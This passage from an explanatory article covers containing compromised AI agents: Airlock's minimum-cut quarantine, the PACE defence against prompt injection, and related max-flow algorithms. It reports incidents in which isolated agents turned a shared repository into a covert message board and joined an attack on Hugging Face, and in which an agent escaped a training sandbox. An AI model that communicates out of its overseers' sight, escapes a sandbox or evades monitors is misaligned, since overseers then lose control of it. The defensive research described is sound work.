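Approving links before they open removes this window. The gateway holds a request for a new tool or permission while a program adds the proposed link to the graph and checks whether it would complete a path to the resource. If it would, the gateway refuses the request. This works for links that the company's own systems create, but a password in a shared document opens a link without any request, so the company also needs a way to react quickly.

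### Airlock and the agents it controls

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes minimum cuts on a network of running agents. It starts from an alert that one agent has produced a bad output, such as a corrupted schedule. Other agents may already have read that output, so stopping the first agent may be too late. Airlock is meant to keep the effects of the bad output from reaching protected actions, such as commands to a device, without stopping unrelated work.

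An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep a cut up to date while agents run. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared package repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

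Airlock runs on top of EdgeCitadel, software that starts the agents and carries out their actions. Each site, usually one computer, has a supervising program called a daemon. The agents hold no device credentials, so every message and outside action has to go through a daemon. When one agent starts another, the new agent's permissions must lie within both the administrator's grant for that agent and the permissions of its parent:

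Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

For example, if the parent may read a calendar and control lamps, and the administrator lets the child control lamps and locks, the child can only control lamps. Starting more agents therefore never adds authority. The daemon also ends tasks that run too long or exceed their quotas.

These limits don't stop an agent from acting on bad data within its permissions, so each daemon keeps a journal of what every agent read, wrote and did, and a central coordinator combines the journals into a graph of influence. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the daemon assumes it used all of them. Airlock calls an agent or file tainted if it is the source of the fault or if it used something already tainted. Taint therefore spreads only along time-respecting paths, so an agent that read the schedule before it was corrupted isn't tainted.

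By default, Airlock responds to an alert with full quarantine, which pauses every tainted task and blocks its outputs. This doesn't require calculating a minimum cut. Its other option, the optimized cut, looks for a less disruptive set of controls.

### The live graph and the deadline rule

The graph of influence keeps growing, and most of it describes events that nobody can undo. The optimized cut therefore uses a second, live graph containing only running tasks, undelivered messages, pending actions and whatever each task's permissions would let it do next. The graph of influence grew from 310 to 8,164 nodes over 40 simulated workflows, while the live graph shrank from 371 to 311.

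The tainted tasks are the starting points in the live graph, and the protected actions are the resource. Airlock can pause a task, hold its outputs or a single message, or revoke a permission or credential. Each control's weight is a rough estimate of the healthy work it would stop, and stopping tainted work adds nothing to that weight.

A control helps only if it takes effect before the harmful action does. Airlock counts a control as removing a link only if

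present time + 0.05 s + control delay < earliest time the action could happen

The default control delay is 0.4 seconds, so the calculation can't rely on revoking the lamp permission if a lamp command could run in 0.3 seconds. It can if the command is due in 7.6 seconds, the median wait for the first preventable command in one test.

### One maximum flow for nested controls

One control can remove several links, so choosing the lowest-weight set of controls is a minimum label cut problem, which is NP-hard in general. But most of Airlock's controls are nested. Pausing a task removes all its outgoing links, blocking its outside actions removes some of those links, and revoking one permission removes fewer still. An ordinary minimum cut can handle nested controls.

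Suppose an agent can message a colleague, print a document and switch on a lamp, and the company has three controls:

- Pausing the agent stops all three actions and costs 5.
- Blocking its device commands stops the printer and the lamp and costs 2.
- Revoking the lamp permission stops only the lamp and costs 1.

The graph represents these controls as a chain of three links, agent→X, X→Y and Y→Z, with capacities 5, 2 and 1. The link to the colleague starts at X, the link to the printer at Y and the link to the lamp at Z, and none of these can be cut directly. Cutting a link of the chain blocks everything beyond it, just as the matching control would. The minimum cut is 1 if only the lamp needs protection, 2 if the printer does too, and 5 if the colleague could also pass the bad data to a protected device.

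Zhan and colleagues prove that one maximum-flow calculation gives the best answer whenever each control acts at a single node and any two controls at the same node are either nested or share no links. A control that stopped the colleague and the printer but not the lamp would break this condition, because it would partly overlap with the control that blocks device commands. A credential shared by several tasks would also break it.

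Airlock checks the condition before each calculation. If the condition isn't met, the program tries every combination of the exceptional controls when there are 12 or fewer, and uses integer programming when there are more. In a check, 298 of 300 artificial cases met the condition.

### Blocking broadly before releasing

The agents keep working while Airlock calculates, so the cut could be out of date before it takes effect. The optimized cut therefore begins with more restrictions than it expects to need:

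1. **Block.** Airlock applies a first cut and labels every task that tainted data could still reach. Any new message or action from a labelled task starts out blocked. If a protected action is due too soon for the cut to stop it reliably, Airlock also holds everything that leaves the tainted tasks.
2. **Confirm.** Each daemon reports that its controls are in force and gives the matching position in its journal. The coordinator reads every journal up to that position, so it learns of anything that got through earlier. It treats the fault as contained only if the controls separate all tainted tasks from the protected actions.
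3. **Release.** Airlock computes a new minimum cut on the updated graph and applies any controls that it adds. It then lifts each temporary hold that the cut doesn't need, after checking that the remaining controls still block every path.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected target after the second step is complete, whatever new messages or tasks the agents create. The proof resembles the one for a complete cut, but it allows new links as long as those from the tainted side start out closed. In a simplified model, tainted actions got through in 31 of 400 runs when the procedure labelled only the tasks already tainted and not those the taint could still reach.

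The proof also assumes that every action passes through a daemon, that the journals are accurate and that the alert identifies the true source. It doesn't cover actions between the alert and the confirmation.

### Tests against simpler controls

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls built into A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. They gave each system the same workflows and planted the same bad outputs. They counted a run as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alert.

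| Control | Clean runs out of 42 | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| A2A, block the faulty agent's output | 0 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent failed when other agents had already read its output. LangGraph, another agent framework, can return a workflow to an earlier checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint was clean in all 18 runs, but it preserved only 16% of the healthy work and repeated 25 outside actions.

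The evidence for the optimized cut over quarantine is weaker than the table suggests. In matched pairs of runs, the optimized cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work, which could easily be chance. It did much better in ten runs where tainted agents took undeclared actions and started many new tasks, keeping 100% of the healthy work while quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 paired simulations with spreading faults, the optimized cut kept 0.76 points less work than quarantine and was clean 0.91 points more often. In the main tests it also needed about twice as many control messages, so quarantine is a reasonable default.

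Finding the exact minimum made little difference in these tests. Zhan and colleagues also tried a greedy method, which repeatedly chose the control with the lowest cost per link removed. Across 16 test conditions, the exact cut kept more work than the greedy method in two, less in three and about the same in eleven. Most tainted branches had only one or two places to cut, so both methods usually found the same answer. Most of the benefit over cancelling agents comes from tracing which agents read the bad output and having precise controls.

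Zhan and colleagues also ran Airlock with real language models in a small building with three meeting rooms and a lobby. They corrupted a calendar booking, which the models adopted in every run with a fault. Neither version of Airlock let a wrong lamp command or announcement through after the alert. When the corruption reached all the rooms, quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of six schedule questions, while the optimized cut let it answer five correctly.

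An agent that is left running can also continue to make mistakes. In another smart-home test, the corrupted schedule was already in an assistant's memory by the time of the alert. The optimized cut revoked only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, because the test didn't treat the assistant's replies as something to protect. This kept the lamp safe, but the assistant gave about 33 tainted answers per run and no correct ones.

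### Limits on scale and on the agents covered

In a stress test, 63 agents worked across 16, 32 or 63 sites simulated on two computers. Only 1 of the 22 runs was clean, and it had 16 sites. The coordinator couldn't read the journals fast enough, and at 63 sites it was typically 52 to 91 seconds behind. Airlock never wrongly declared a fault contained or released a hold too early, but tainted actions happened before it detected them. Zhan and colleagues put the limit of their single coordinator at roughly ten agents on three computers.

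Most of the tests also gave Airlock the true source of the fault. In 36 other runs, the alert identified only a later symptom, and Airlock started from that symptom. Of these runs, 27 were clean. The nine failures all came from a workflow in which the original fault had also reached other branches.

The most important limit is that Airlock's threat model excludes agents that adapt to evade it. The proof covers any sequence of actions that pass through the daemons, but an agent trying to escape would look for an action that bypasses them or for a flaw in one of them. The tests therefore show how well Airlock contains mistakes and planted instructions, but provide little evidence of how well it would contain an agent looking for a way around it.

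### Computing time and control delay

Airlock took about 0.1 seconds to build the live graph and solve it, and computing the maximum flow took less than 0.04 milliseconds of that. Sending a command to the busiest site and getting confirmation took 2.3 seconds or less in 99% of cases. At 2.3 seconds, building and solving the graph made up only about 4% of the total time, so a faster algorithm would barely have helped.

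The slowest confirmations also took much longer than the 0.4 seconds the deadline rule allows for. The confirmation step prevents Airlock from releasing holds too early when this happens, but an action may still get through first. With 4 seconds of added control delay, a version that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs. The version with the deadline rule let none through, but a difference of one run is weak evidence.

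Halting the whole agent can take longer. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the access graph, this removes the agent's node and all its links at once. According to a news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop, and the servers that run the model refuse the job's next request. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache of earlier authorizations. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it.

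A 35-second halt is much faster than OpenAI's response to one earlier incident. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. But the agent in the example needs only 20 seconds, so a 35-second halt would come too late even if it began the moment a new link appeared.

Detection can take far longer than either the calculation or the halt. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced concerning activity. In that time, an agent that needs 20 seconds per link could use 90 links in a row. Stopping the model doesn't stop programs it has already started elsewhere, such as a package on the build server.

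### Updating a flow when links change

Airlock's graphs are small enough to solve from scratch each time. On a network with millions of links, a program can save time by starting from the previous maximum flow.

When a link appears, the old flow is still valid, so the program only has to look for new augmenting paths. Suppose the document store's export feature adds the link W→C, with capacity 1, to the example network. One search finds the path A→G→W→C→D, which raises the flow from 7 to 8. The next search finds no path, so 8 is the new maximum, which matches the minimum cut found earlier for this network.

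When a link disappears, the program cancels the flow that used it and searches again for an augmenting path. If the company deletes G→C from the original network, the flow drops from 7 to 5. The next search finds none, so 5 is the new maximum. If capacities are whole numbers, updating the flow after adding or deleting a link of capacity u takes at most u successful searches and one that fails. Each search takes time proportional to the number of links.

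Checking that an existing cut still holds is easier than finding a new one, because the program only has to track which nodes the agent can reach. If links are added but never removed, the program can keep a list of these nodes and extend it when a new link starts at one of them. Each node joins the list at most once and the program follows each link at most once, so the total work over all the additions is at most proportional to the size of the final network. This method suits the cautious assumption that an agent's access never shrinks.

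Theorists have found fast methods for some harder versions. In 2024, Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues published *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs*, which covers networks that only gain links. Their algorithm detects the first addition that lets the flow reach a chosen threshold, and its total running time over all additions is m^(1+o(1)), where m is the final number of links. A company could use this threshold to trigger an alarm when the minimum cut exceeds its budget. Jan van den Brand and colleagues published a similar result that year for networks that only lose links.

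These methods don't track the exact maximum flow after every change. Doing so probably takes time close to n per change, where n is the number of nodes, even if links are only added, never removed. Søren Dahlgaard showed this in 2016 by assuming the online matrix-vector conjecture, which concerns the time needed to multiply a fixed matrix by vectors that arrive one at a time.

### Lower bounds after the refutation of SETH

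Dahlgaard's result is a conditional lower bound, a proof that a faster algorithm for one problem would give a surprisingly fast algorithm for another. Many such proofs relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the assumption that no method for testing whether a logical formula can be true is much faster, in the worst case, than trying every combination of values. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation affects some bounds for changing networks but not others:

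| Task | Conditional lower bound | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the agent can reach the resource as links come and go | About n steps per change, or about n² per answer | Online matrix-vector conjecture | Unaffected |
| Track the exact maximum flow as links come and go | About n steps per change or answer | At least one of SETH and two other conjectures | Holds if either of the other two is true |
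| Count the nodes the agent can reach as links come and go | About m steps per change, or a very slow answer | SETH | Has lost this support |
| Find the maximum flow between every pair of nodes in a sparse network | About n³ steps | SETH, by way of a related problem | Holds only if the related problem is hard |

Monika Henzinger and colleagues proved the first bound in 2015. Amir Abboud, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Huacheng Yu proved the second the same year, and designed it to hold even if any one conjecture is false. Its other two assumptions concern finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and computing shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. Abboud and Vassilevska Williams proved the third bound in 2014.

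The fourth bound matters to a company that wants a separate minimum cut for each agent and resource. Robert Krauthgamer and Ohad Trabelsi proved it by starting from MAX-CNF-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions of a logical formula as possible. Their proof is still valid, so the bound would hold if MAX-CNF-SAT turned out to be hard enough.

Losing a lower bound removes one reason to expect that no faster algorithm exists, but it doesn't supply such an algorithm. For most companies, a faster algorithm would make little practical difference, because one search of a network with a million links usually takes well under a second and the controls take longer than that to take effect.

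### A cut for every tool call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the race by making the decision immediately before each tool call runs. Its system, also called PACE, holds the call while it checks where the arguments came from and what the call would do. It is meant to stop prompt injection, including instructions hidden in tool descriptions or in an agent's memory.

PACE builds a graph of what influenced the call. Suppose an agent reads a web page and a customer record, then proposes an email. The recipient's address comes from the page, the body from the record and the subject from the user's request. Each argument links to a node for the email call, which has a single link to a final node for the effect of sending the email. PACE looks for paths to that effect from protected data, such as the customer record, and untrusted data, such as the page. If PACE's rules classify the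 effect as safe, no cut is needed.

The capacity of a link in the proposed call is the lowest cost of any available action that reliably breaks it. Links from earlier calls have infinite capacity because PACE can't change what has already happened. The agent has already read the page, so PACE can stop the page's influence only by changing or blocking the email.

Every path to the effect therefore goes through one of the call's arguments and then through the final link. This leaves two options: block the whole call, or break the link from every argument that a path can reach. The minimum cut is the cheaper of the two:

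min(cost of blocking the call, total cost of breaking all the affected argument links)

If blocking the email has a weight of 5, and replacing the recipient and replacing the body each have a weight of 2, the minimum cut replaces both, for a total weight of 4. If blocking has a weight of 3, the minimum cut blocks the email instead. PACE can find the affected arguments with a single search, so it doesn't need a maximum-flow calculation for this graph.

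In practice, PACE almost always blocks the call. Replacing an argument counts as breaking the link only if the new value reveals nothing about the old one and the call would have happened regardless of the argument. Usually nobody can guarantee the second condition when a language model chose the call. In one benchmark, PACE proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and none of those cuts led to an edited call that ran.

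A separate part of PACE checks the call's effects against permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Planted text can't add to these permissions. Nine checks cover matters such as the operation, the recipient, the budget and whether the permission has expired.

### Which part of PACE stops the attacks

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight security benchmarks with three families of language models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for the lowest in 14 and was beaten in three. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the worst group of attacks succeeded every time against an undefended GPT model and 8.1% of the time when PACE protected the model. Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by less than three percentage points.

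A third part, boundary adaptation, adjusts the final decision to avoid needless refusals. Li and colleagues switched the parts on and off over 1,167 test cases to find out which ones mattered.

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | PASB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Effect checks only | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
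| Cut and effect checks | 0% | 65.2% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The cut alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks mainly by blocking almost everything. On PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants, it stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that had succeeded. The effect checks stopped all the attacks on both benchmarks and left much more of the ordinary work intact. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to these checks and found no security benefit that required all three parts. Ordinary work also suffered more on some of these cases than on the full benchmarks. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, the complete system reduced the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%.

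The guarantee that Li and colleagues proved doesn't cover the version they tested. In the certified version, the final action must preserve the cut, and PACE checks the effects again after any change to the call. If the effect checks pass, the tested version can restore a call that the cut blocked. It can also apply certain repairs without checking the result. Restoring a call reopens the path the cut closed, so the separation theorem no longer applies, even if the user authorized the call. The certified version would avoid this problem but would probably refuse many more legitimate requests.

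In a small adaptive-attack test, a language model rewrote its attacks after seeing how the agent and PACE responded. It had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets, and succeeded on 21 against the undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends up to 11.4%.

Li and colleagues also chose only targets outside the user's permissions. Of the 629 AgentDojo combinations they examined, about 40% had a target that the authorization check would have allowed. An attacker who needs only what the user has already permitted is therefore more likely to succeed than the attacks in this test.

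### When advance vetting cannot replace runtime checks

Approving a tool before it connects can prevent an unwanted link from opening, but it may not justify removing the checks on each later call. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill whose code emails whatever text the model supplies. One version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while another's tell it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code and tool interface, so a reviewer who examines only those can't tell them apart.

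Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call an approval process sound if it removes checks from an outgoing connection only when changing a secret could not noticeably change what leaves through it. Suppose two conditions hold:

- The evidence leads to the same judgement for a safe version of a tool and one that leaks.
- An attacker can create a situation in which the second version does leak.

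A sound process that relies only on that judgement must then keep the checks on both versions, because it has to treat them alike and the second would leak without them.

The theorem doesn't apply if the evidence can distinguish the two versions. For example, if the code fixes every argument, a reviewer may be able to prove that no secret can affect the call. Reading the instructions may also help, but an attacker can sometimes reword them to change their effect without changing the reviewer's judgement. In the email example, the difference becomes visible only after the model has written the message, so the last chance to stop the leak is just before the tool sends the message.
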